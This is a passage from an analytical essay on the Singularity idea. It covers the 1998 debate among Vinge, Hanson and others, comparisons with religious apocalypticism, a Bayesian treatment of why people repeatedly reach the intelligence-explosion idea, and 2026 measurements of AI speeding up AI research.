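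Vinge also suggested how to tell whether the Singularity was coming. He would bet against it if programmers went on specifying exactly what each system would do, but thought it was probably on its way if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, more biological methods. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks, which people train instead of writing line by line, so by this test the Singularity now looks more likely.

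### Insects, goldfish and park benches

A popular argument was that superhuman minds would be as far above us as we are above insects, so trying to understand them was hopeless. Finney pointed out that insects probably understand nothing at all, so their failure to understand people is little evidence of how creatures that do understand things would cope with something cleverer. But insects do have a working model of their surroundings, and Finney argued that it deals with humans fairly well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people who want to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. He concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to following their thoughts.

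This is limited comfort, because a butterfly can avoid a hand but has no concept of a decision to build houses on its meadow, and the houses affect butterflies more than the occasional collector does.

Hanson answered Vinge's goldfish comparison in a similar way. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand us because it cannot think abstractly, whereas people can think abstractly and follow explanations. Damien Sullivan, another of the 13, had made a more technical argument on the list that July. Given enough memory, any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, and people can work through a program by hand. So if a machine can emulate a person, a person can emulate the machine. Sullivan admitted that the understanding might arrive too late to be useful, like an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. Memory is a bigger problem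 than he suggested, since nobody can hold even a modest program in their head. A person can also carry out every step of a calculation without seeing what it is for.

Clemmensen did not think anything useful could be known. Hanson had derived in a paper how superintelligences would behave, assuming that there would be several and that they would want to expand. Clemmensen objected that even if a superintelligence checked the reasoning and found it correct, it might see some reason for all of them to merge instead. This is a fair warning about assumptions, but he did not apply it to his own paper, in which he had been sure enough of the outcome to advise against trying to improve it.

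Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, objected that if we could not know anything about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not foresee the effects of our actions. He thought we could know something, since the people who built a superintelligence would be able to influence its values, and its values would determine how it used its power. A serious mistake could give it values that nobody intended. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

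Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. In the debate he defended only a milder claim, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

### Earlier hopes of transcendence

The novelist David Brin compared the Singularity with a tradition he called techno-transcendentalism, in which clever people trust knowledge or technology to lift humanity to a higher state. Marxists and Freudians had expected the right theory to make people happier. Others had put their hopes in eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies and, most recently, encryption. People with such hopes often felt some contempt for ordinary society, which Brin noted is often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

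Despite his warning about hopes of this kind, Brin declared that he believed in the Singularity because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us. This is a reason to want a singularity but not to expect one, so Brin had done what he was warning against. Vinge was unusually candid in reply. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was at least self-deceiving.

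Alexander Chislenko, who was designing an economy of software agents, argued that each new hope looks better founded than the last because people get excited about whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to slow down. First it was population, then energy use, then space travel, then computing. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people have this habit but thought computing was a special case, since powerful computers might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a good answer to Chislenko, but it relies on a link between computing power and intelligence that the other commenters disputed.

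Near the end, Hanson gave up and wrote "O.K. Uncle" after Vinge had said once more how little his concept specified. Hanson had assumed that Vinge had a definite theory to examine, but now thought that by "singularity" Vinge meant roughly that big changes would come when superhuman minds did. Hanson thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about when and how fast this would happen were separate from the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them.

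### A better word

One of the 13, Peter McCluskey, wanted to replace the word. He thought its mathematical sense encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect everything to change at once, and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked this, and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its suggestion that something goes to infinity. But he noted that people might associate "transcendence" with religion.

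Six years later, Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, raised the matter again in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). He complained that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. His example of an earlier singularity was language. Our ancestors before speech could not have understood poetry no matter how long someone explained it, yet nobody could identify the exact moment when language became capable of Shakespeare. He wanted a word that suggested a blind corner, which you can't see around until you get there. Templeton also wrote that $1/x$ rises "exponentially" as $x$ approaches zero, though no exponential curve has a singularity, so even someone explaining the mathematics could get it wrong.

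Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that Templeton was assuming a slow change. If a machine improved itself very rapidly, people might look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". Atkins added that Vinge had meant a specific moment, the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Templeton answered in January 2006 that there had been several singularities before and might be more, so the word did not deserve a capital letter. He added that even people who lived after one might not be sure when it had happened.

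Atkins and Templeton were really disagreeing about the speed of the change. Atkins could be right about the 75.8 hours and Templeton could still be right about the mathematics, because a curve can be very steep without becoming infinite. Other readers suggested the names "technological phase change", "tipping point" and "the Emergence". Damien Broderick suggested "the Spike", the title of his own book, and Yudkowsky suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day". One commenter thought people only needed a label that they could pronounce and that nobody else was using. None of the alternatives replaced "the Singularity".

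### Religion in secular form

The comparison with religion began among people who took the Singularity seriously. In his comment for the symposium, Yudkowsky called the Singularity's last stage "the Techno-Rapture", after some Christians' belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Anders Sandberg complained that people ended discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers say "It is the Will of God".

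Later writers joked about the comparison. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wrote that books about the Singularity are as common in computer science departments as "Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their comic novel on the subject *The Rapture of the Nerds*. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Lanier's line in a serious argument that "apocalyptic theology" runs through popular books on robots and AI.

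People who call the Singularity a religion may mean that its believers behave like a religious movement, or that their argument comes from religion. Either could be true without the other, since such a movement could form around a sound forecast, and an economist with no followers could restate a religious prophecy in equations.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, makes the claim about behaviour by discussing transhumanism, a movement that includes many believers in the Singularity. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups do this when they give their members a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, extends the comparison to the whole technology industry,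 which he thinks has its own deities, moral codes and threats of damnation.

The groups generally answer that they are "philosophical" and "scientific". They have a point about the definition, which would also cover a good deal of ordinary philosophy. But some believers have behaved very much as Geraci describes. Yudkowsky announced in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. Clemmensen thought that a purely rational society would divert all useful resources from other research to bringing it about. Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest". Others don't fit the description well. A reporter for *Popular Science* visited Singularity University and rejected the word "cultish", and when Geraci visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people there told him that they had never discussed such ideas.

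The anthropologist Beth Singler (2017) finds it odd that the firmest believers in AI are vehemently secular yet use religious language. In an interview with Farsight, she suggested that they want analogies that suit the awesome power they have in mind, and that in Europe and North America a broadly Protestant idea of God supplies them. If so, much of the language is only metaphor. In 2010, a member of LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to create it. Some readers were seriously distressed, which is harder to explain in this way because metaphors don't usually distress people. Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes how this thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and treats the expectation of such a being as implicit religion.

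The claim about content needs different evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, hope for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there. He argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's writing has all three. The table adds a fourth similarity he discusses and compares each with Good's argument.

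| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Good people suffer in a world ruled by evil | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly and die | Absent |
| God will soon establish a new kingdom | Technology will soon create a paradise in cyberspace | Machines become far more intelligent, with good or terrible results |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines | Absent |
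| God has already decided the outcome | Evolution makes the outcome inevitable | The explosion follows if people build the first machine |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions closely resemble religious apocalypticism. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both traditions expect two stages. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with a new creation. In the modern version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life. Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that religion affects what people expect of machines. Shinto priests have performed rituals to welcome industrial robots into Japanese factories, and popular Japanese books on robots do not promise an escape from the body.

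But hardly any of this bears on the argument for a self-improvement loop. Good assumed that a machine could be better than people at designing machines, and that its improvements would keep coming. Neither premise appears in Revelation or depends on anyone wanting to live forever. Religion may well explain why Kurzweil's readers hope for immortality and why so many predicted dates fall within the lifetime of the person predicting them, but it doesn't affect the strength of the argument that Hanson and More attacked in 1998.

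Believers can also reply that an idea may come from religion and still be true. Geraci does not deny this, but says that the religious themes deserve public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate. Vinge had already made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky's comment. He felt a strong urge to agree that the Singularity was both good and inevitable, then noticed that the same pair of claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, true or not. "But ... sometimes the combo assertion is true!" he added, and proposed to find out by comparing the scenarios with events as they unfolded.

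## Why people keep reaching the idea, and what that shows

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser asked on LessWrong whether Democritus could have predicted an intelligence explosion. Democritus, a Greek philosopher born around 460 BC, taught that everything, including the soul, consists of atoms moving in empty space. Muehlhauser wrote that an intelligence explosion follows from physicalism and scientific progress "and not much else". If he was right, it makes sense that people keep working the idea out for themselves, but it is very surprising that no known author wrote it down before the twentieth century.

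### From atoms to an explosion

Muehlhauser marked the argument as speculation. It has five premises:

1. Human intelligence comes from the working of physical parts of the body.
2. Science keeps progressing, so scientists will eventually understand how those parts work.
3. Once they understand intelligence, they can improve it.
4. They can use the improved intelligence to improve intelligence further.
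5. There is plenty of room above the human level.

An atomist already accepted that intelligence is physical. Muehlhauser cited the physicians Herophilos and Erasistratus, who were working out what the nerves and veins do, as a sign that people were beginning to understand its machinery. They lived about a century after Democritus, so only later atomists could have heard of them. Muehlhauser also thought the Greeks had good evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level, but he didn't say what that evidence was. He gave no argument for the fourth premise, the self-improvement loop.

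He compared the case with natural selection, which follows from variation, heredity and selection. The Greeks had plenty of evidence for all three, yet nobody worked out the theory until the nineteenth century. He suspected that the idea of an intelligence explosion had to wait for the computer because people could not imagine intelligence moving from the human brain to something faster, more dependable and easier to enlarge.

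That explanation weakens his claim. If people also needed the idea of a thinking machine, which took more than two thousand years to appear, then the explosion doesn't follow from physicalism and scientific progress alone.

### What his readers doubted

Several readers thought the idea looked obvious to Muehlhauser only because he already knew it. One pointed out that Aristotle had discussed something like natural selection and rejected it. In the view Aristotle described, which he linked to the earlier philosopher Empedocles, front teeth are sharp by coincidence, and creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived while the others died out. Another reader argued that the hard part of Darwin's theory was the claim that selection, beyond merely happening, produced nearly all the diversity of life. To believe that, the reader said, people needed fossils, comparisons of hundreds of species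 and evidence that the Earth is very old.

Hindsight can also hide good reasons for rejecting an idea that turned out to be true. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the sun. Other astronomers replied that the stars should then seem to shift as the Earth moved, and nobody could see them do so. Either the Earth stood still or the stars were extremely far away. The stars are that far away, but the astronomers were not foolish to doubt it given the evidence they had.

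Readers were also troubled that Democritus had no computers to observe. One listed the ideas a person must combine to arrive at an intelligence explosion, including that a general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure and that thinking doesn't depend on what the thinker is made of. Neither idea would have come naturally to Democritus, because no Greek machine did anything like thinking.

Others doubted that the Greeks expected science to progress. One reader remembered growing up feeling that history was over, and realising only in their thirties that they were living in it and that it was speeding up. They could not imagine anticipating an intelligence explosion without first seeing that something like one had already happened. Somebody answered that the atomists did believe the world changed, as the Roman poet Lucretius shows. This is true, but Lucretius ends his history of civilisation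 with the arts advancing step by step to their highest point, and a belief in progress that stops there does not help anyone predict an explosion.

The most interesting objection was to the self-improvement loop itself. One reader argued that there may be some level of engineering skill below which a mind cannot start the loop, and that evolved minds like ours may never reach it. The reader agreed that physics allows minds far more powerful than ours, since nothing suggests that human brains are near the physical limit, but said it does not follow that we can get there by self-improvement. The reader compared this with travel to other galaxies, which physics permits but which may require more resources than anyone could gather.

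Another reader imagined looking through their own source code for whatever limited their score on a memory exercise, and suspected they would find no single line to change. If abilities depend on the whole system, a mind can be intelligent and understand its own workings in detail without knowing how to improve them. So the claim "once we understand it, we can improve it" needs an argument. Self-improvement may still be possible, since people already improve AI systems without finding such a line, mostly by training them on more data with more computing power.

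An exchange of comments suggests that the Greeks were closer to the idea than these objections imply. As a child, one commenter noticed that their father was trying to avoid his own parents' mistakes. They concluded that they would grow up better than he had and raise better children in turn, until eventually their descendants were "rad as all get-out". A reply pointed out that Plato has this idea in the *Republic*, where good upbringing produces better people, who bring up their own children better still. Plato was writing about character, not machines, but he described the same feedback, in which each improved generation improves the next. He lacked a reason to think that it could run quickly or go very far.

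### What each explanation predicts

One reader, who doubted that the idea was rare, suggested instead that people may have invented natural selection, atomism and the intelligence explosion many times. We may know of so few cases because most inventors had no reason to write their ideas down and nobody had a reason to preserve them. Democritus may have thought of the intelligence explosion himself. Only fragments of his books survive, so its absence from them is almost no evidence that he didn't.

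We can compare these explanations with the versions of the idea published from 1863 onwards. The table also includes the possible explanation Muehlhauser favoured in his timeline, that people mostly got the idea from one another.

| Explanation | When versions should appear | Who should write them | How it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism and belief in progress are enough | Whenever both are common, so by the late 1700s | Materialist philosophers | Badly: no known version before 1929 |
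| People also need computers | After the mid-1940s | People who work with computers | Well for Good, Minsky and Solomonoff, badly for Wright and Campbell |
| People often think of it but seldom record it | At any time, and more often once recording is easy | All sorts of people, mostly unknown | Well for claims on email lists, but dated proof is missing |
| People pass it on | In clusters after each publication | Friends, colleagues and readers of earlier authors | Well for most versions after 1950, but it can't explain the first |

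Eighteenth-century France is a better test of Muehlhauser's claim than ancient Greece. Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747, and by the 1790s the Marquis de Condorcet was arguing that human progress had no fixed limit. Condorcet also suggested that better education might improve the faculties that children inherit, which is close to Plato's version. So both of Muehlhauser's main premises, physicalism and progress, were in print in French within fifty years of each other. Yet no writer of the time is known for describing a machine that designs a better machine, so the two premises seem not to have been enough to produce the idea.

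People didn't need computers to reach the idea either, since Wright and Campbell wrote before anyone had built an electronic one. They could draw on a century of industrial machinery and the theory of evolution. Butler had both in 1863, but in his account people still designed the machines. The idea of a machine that thinks was rare outside fiction until the 1940s. Within about a decade of its becoming respectable, a statistician described the self-improvement loop in print.

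The idea first appeared in cheap magazines, which also fits the explanation that people who had it seldom wrote it down. A philosopher who had the idea in 1800 might have found it too silly to publish, whereas *Weird Tales* and its rivals paid for such ideas. But the magazines and the machinery arrived at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Hardly any evidence could count against the claim that many discoveries went unrecorded. A few letters or diaries from before 1929 that clearly describe the loop would support it strongly, but their absence means less because few people have looked. I think the dates reflect a mixture of causes. The ingredients were available by the 1860s, few people had anywhere to publish the result until the 1920s, and after 1950 most people who wrote about it could have heard it from somebody else.

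### Ten discoverers or one source

Whatever the reason people keep reaching the idea, it is tempting to treat each new case as a point in its favour. Suppose you think there is one chance in five that the idea is sound, meaning that a machine better than people at designing machines really would set off an intelligence explosion. The odds are then 1 to 4. You hear of someone who reached the idea independently, and you judge that this is 1.5 times as likely to happen if the idea is sound as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, you multiply the odds by 1.5. After ten independent discoveries they are

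$$\frac{1}{4}\times 1.5^{10}\approx 14.4,$$

or 14.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 94 percent.

If all ten people got the idea from the same novel, they count as one discovery. You multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, and the probability rises from 20 to about 27 percent. If the ten drew on three separate sources, you multiply three times, and it rises to about 46 percent.

The calculation depends on the figure of 1.5, which is invented. If an unsound version of the idea would attract people just as often, the right figure is 1, and the probability stays at 20 percent however many people reach the idea. You may also be unsure which figure is right. Suppose that, if the idea is unsound, 1 and 1.5 are equally likely to be the right figure. Ten independent discoveries then raise the probability only to about 33 percent. A thousand would hardly raise it further, because ten already nearly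 rule out the less attractive kind of mistake, and people would reach the other kind as often as the truth.

The 94 percent also depends on how you found the ten people. It is correct if you picked them in advance and all ten turned out to have reached the idea. Suppose instead that 5,000 people had the chance, and that each reaches it with a probability of 0.3 percent if it is sound and 0.2 percent if it isn't. The ratio is still 1.5, but you should expect about 15 discoverers if the idea is sound and 10 if it isn't. Finding exactly ten should therefore make you *less* confident that it is sound, lowering the probability to about 9 percent. Nobody knows how many people had the chance to think of the loop, so it isn't clear whether there are more known cases than an unsound idea would produce, or fewer.

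### The argument from common consent

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether the fact that so many people believe in God is evidence that God exists. The claim that it is evidence is called the common consent argument. Cicero used it, and in 1998 Loren Meierding restated it with Bayes' theorem and concluded that it is a valid inductive argument. In *Consensus Gentium* (2011), Thomas Kelly examined a modest version, in which widespread belief is one significant piece of evidence to be weighed with the rest.

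In Kelly's main example, ten people work out a hard calculation separately and all get 138. You can then be fairly confident that the answer is 138, even if you know nothing about the problem. But if nine of them copied the tenth, you should be no more confident than if only the tenth had answered. Kelly's general rule is that agreement supports a belief only if the truth of the belief is part of the best explanation of the agreement. He considered the lack of independence the best objection to the argument about God, because most believers learned their religion from other people.

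The comments on Muehlhauser's post contain an example of someone copying a belief. The reader who compared self-improvement with travel between galaxies admitted that they had first assumed the explosion followed from physicalism because "Luke is a cool guy, and he said so". They changed their mind while writing, then worried that they were missing something because Michael Vassar was smarter than they were, and finally changed it back. A survey taken afterwards would have counted them as another believer, although much of their belief rested on trust in Muehlhauser and Vassar.

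Kelly seems right that even someone who has seen all the evidence may have judged it badly, and can use other people's conclusions as a check. If many people separately notice that a better designer could design a better designer, you are less likely to have made a mistake in following that step. Kelly was disagreeing with John Stuart Mill, who thought that other people's opinions should have little weight with anyone able to examine the reasons directly. On Mill's view, the number of discoverers would be irrelevant here, because Good's argument is short and anyone can read it.

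Whether each improvement makes the next at least as easy depends on how quickly research gets harder. Neither Good nor a teenager thinking about robots in 1975 had data on that, and a thousand people who each assumed that the gains would continue provide no more evidence than one. So the fact that people keep reaching the idea supports the easiest part of the argument, that a machine could use its improvements to make further ones, but is very weak evidence that this would lead to an intelligence explosion.

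Kelly also considered what happens when somebody suggests another reason why people hold a belief. Even an unproven suggestion can weaken the case for the belief, because the belief's truth is no longer the only explanation for why people hold it. Several things would attract people to the idea of a self-improving machine whether or not it is correct. The idea is short and dramatic, it flatters people who value intelligence, and people readily extend any rising curve, as Chislenko did with his son's height.

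A believer could reply, as Kelly's defender of religion does, that people keep the belief after reflecting on it. Someone who got the idea of a self-improving machine from Vinge in 1993 and still finds it convincing after thirty years of criticism has done more than copy it. This adds a little evidence, but less than it would if people who lost interest had stayed on the lists and forums where we would look for them.

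### Wheels that turn by themselves

People can repeatedly reach an idea that is wrong, as they have with perpetual motion. In twelfth-century India, the mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel with tubes partly full of mercury that would supposedly turn forever. In thirteenth-century France, Villard de Honnecourt drew one with swinging mallets. Inventors have proposed wheels like these ever since, and by 1775 the French Academy of Sciences had seen so many that it refused to examine any more.

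The weights on one side of the wheel hang farther from the axle, but there are fewer of them, so the two effects cancel. An inventor can easily notice the longer arm, fail to count the weights, and think he has a working machine. Some inventors probably got the idea from earlier ones, and the design may have travelled from India to Europe, so even here it is hard to say how many discoveries were independent.

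A perpetual motion wheel would have to get enough energy from each turn to drive the next. Good's argument similarly requires each improvement to make the machine able enough to find the next one. In both cases it is easy to notice what one round gains and overlook what the next will require. In 1998 Hanson objected, more or less, that Good's followers had not accounted for how hard further improvements would be to find.

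The conservation of energy forbids a perpetual motion wheel, but no known law forbids a machine to keep improving its own design, and such a machine could draw electricity from outside. Nuclear reactors show that some processes produce enough in each round to more than sustain the next. The history of perpetual motion is therefore no evidence that the loop must fail, but it does show that a mistaken idea can attract clever people for eight hundred years, which is a reason to keep the invented figure of 1.5 close to 1.

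### People who considered it and said no

Someone who works out the self-improvement loop and decides that it would peter out has also reached the idea independently, but probably won't describe this as discovering the Singularity, and may forget about it within a week. A count of people who say they discovered the idea therefore leaves out many who thought of it and rejected it.

Some doubters did leave a record. Hanson and More thought research would get harder too quickly, Moore thought a singularity would probably never occur, and a newcomer to Wei Dai's list expected self-improvement to get stuck, as other searches do. One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that nobody has seen a superintelligence anywhere in space, billions of years after the Big Bang. If intelligence explosions were easy to start, perhaps somebody else would have started one by now. That is some evidence, but its strength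 depends on how many other civilisations there have been, and there may have been none.

Another reader argued that no single day would come when machines overtook people at designing machines. Machines had been taking over parts of the work for decades, such as checking and compiling code, and each part had sped up the rest. On this view, the self-improvement loop is real and began long ago, but has not led to an intelligence explosion. The same discussion included a quotation from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who wrote that the process "could be very fast, could be impossible".

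If each independent rejection is 1.5 times as likely when the idea is unsound, ten rejections cancel ten discoveries, and the probability returns to 20 percent. Six rejections would leave it at about 56 percent. But doubters can share a source as easily as believers. Hanson and More were answering the same essay on the same list, and both relied on past experience with human research.

The views of less informed people on either side should also count. Kelly imagines two people estimating the share of black marbles in an urn. One has seen ten draws, and the other has seen six different ones. The first is better informed but should still move some way towards the second's estimate, because those six draws are evidence too. Similarly, an economist who knows how research slows down and a programmer who knows how software improves have different evidence. Most people who thought of the self-improvement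 loop as teenagers had very little.

### AI systems that do AI research

For most of the idea's history, people could only reason about a machine that helps design its successor, but they can now measure how much such machines help. METR does this partly by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

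The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not show that ability is improving steadily.

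A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a researcher for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

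Results from inside the companies are lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

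Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for the models than doing it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too, with recent ones "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. The weakness matters for the loop because a machine that carries out other people's ideas resembles the compiler of 1988, which could apply an improvement to itself but needed a programmer to think of one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

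Even so, AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, then AI alone makes progress at least 1.5 times as fast. This surprised some people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

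The study measured progress in the models, which is better evidence than asking researchers how much faster they think they work. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Counting lines of code can also mislead. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled how extra code turns into progress. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that every project needs and AI doesn't speed up, even instant, free code can only double their pace. His colleagues disagree about how well his model describes Anthropic, but the limit explains how agents could write many times more code while research sped up only somewhat.

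These measurements show that machines can do a useful share of the work of improving machines. That answers one old doubt about the loop, regardless of how many people have thought of the idea. The measurements are much weaker evidence about whether the process will run away, because a single speed-up is compatible with either outcome.

Suppose the next step in AI's ability would take people six months on their own, but AI doubles their pace, so it takes three months. The improved AI then triples their pace. If the following step is harder and would have taken people nine months, it also takes three months, so progress doesn't speed up even though AI is helping more. If it would have taken them seven months, it takes about ten weeks and progress speeds up. If it would have taken them a year, it takes four months and progress slows down.

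To tell these cases apart, we need to know how fast the problems are getting harder as well as how much the machines help. METR looked for this at Anthropic and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears most directly on Good's unstated premise, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.
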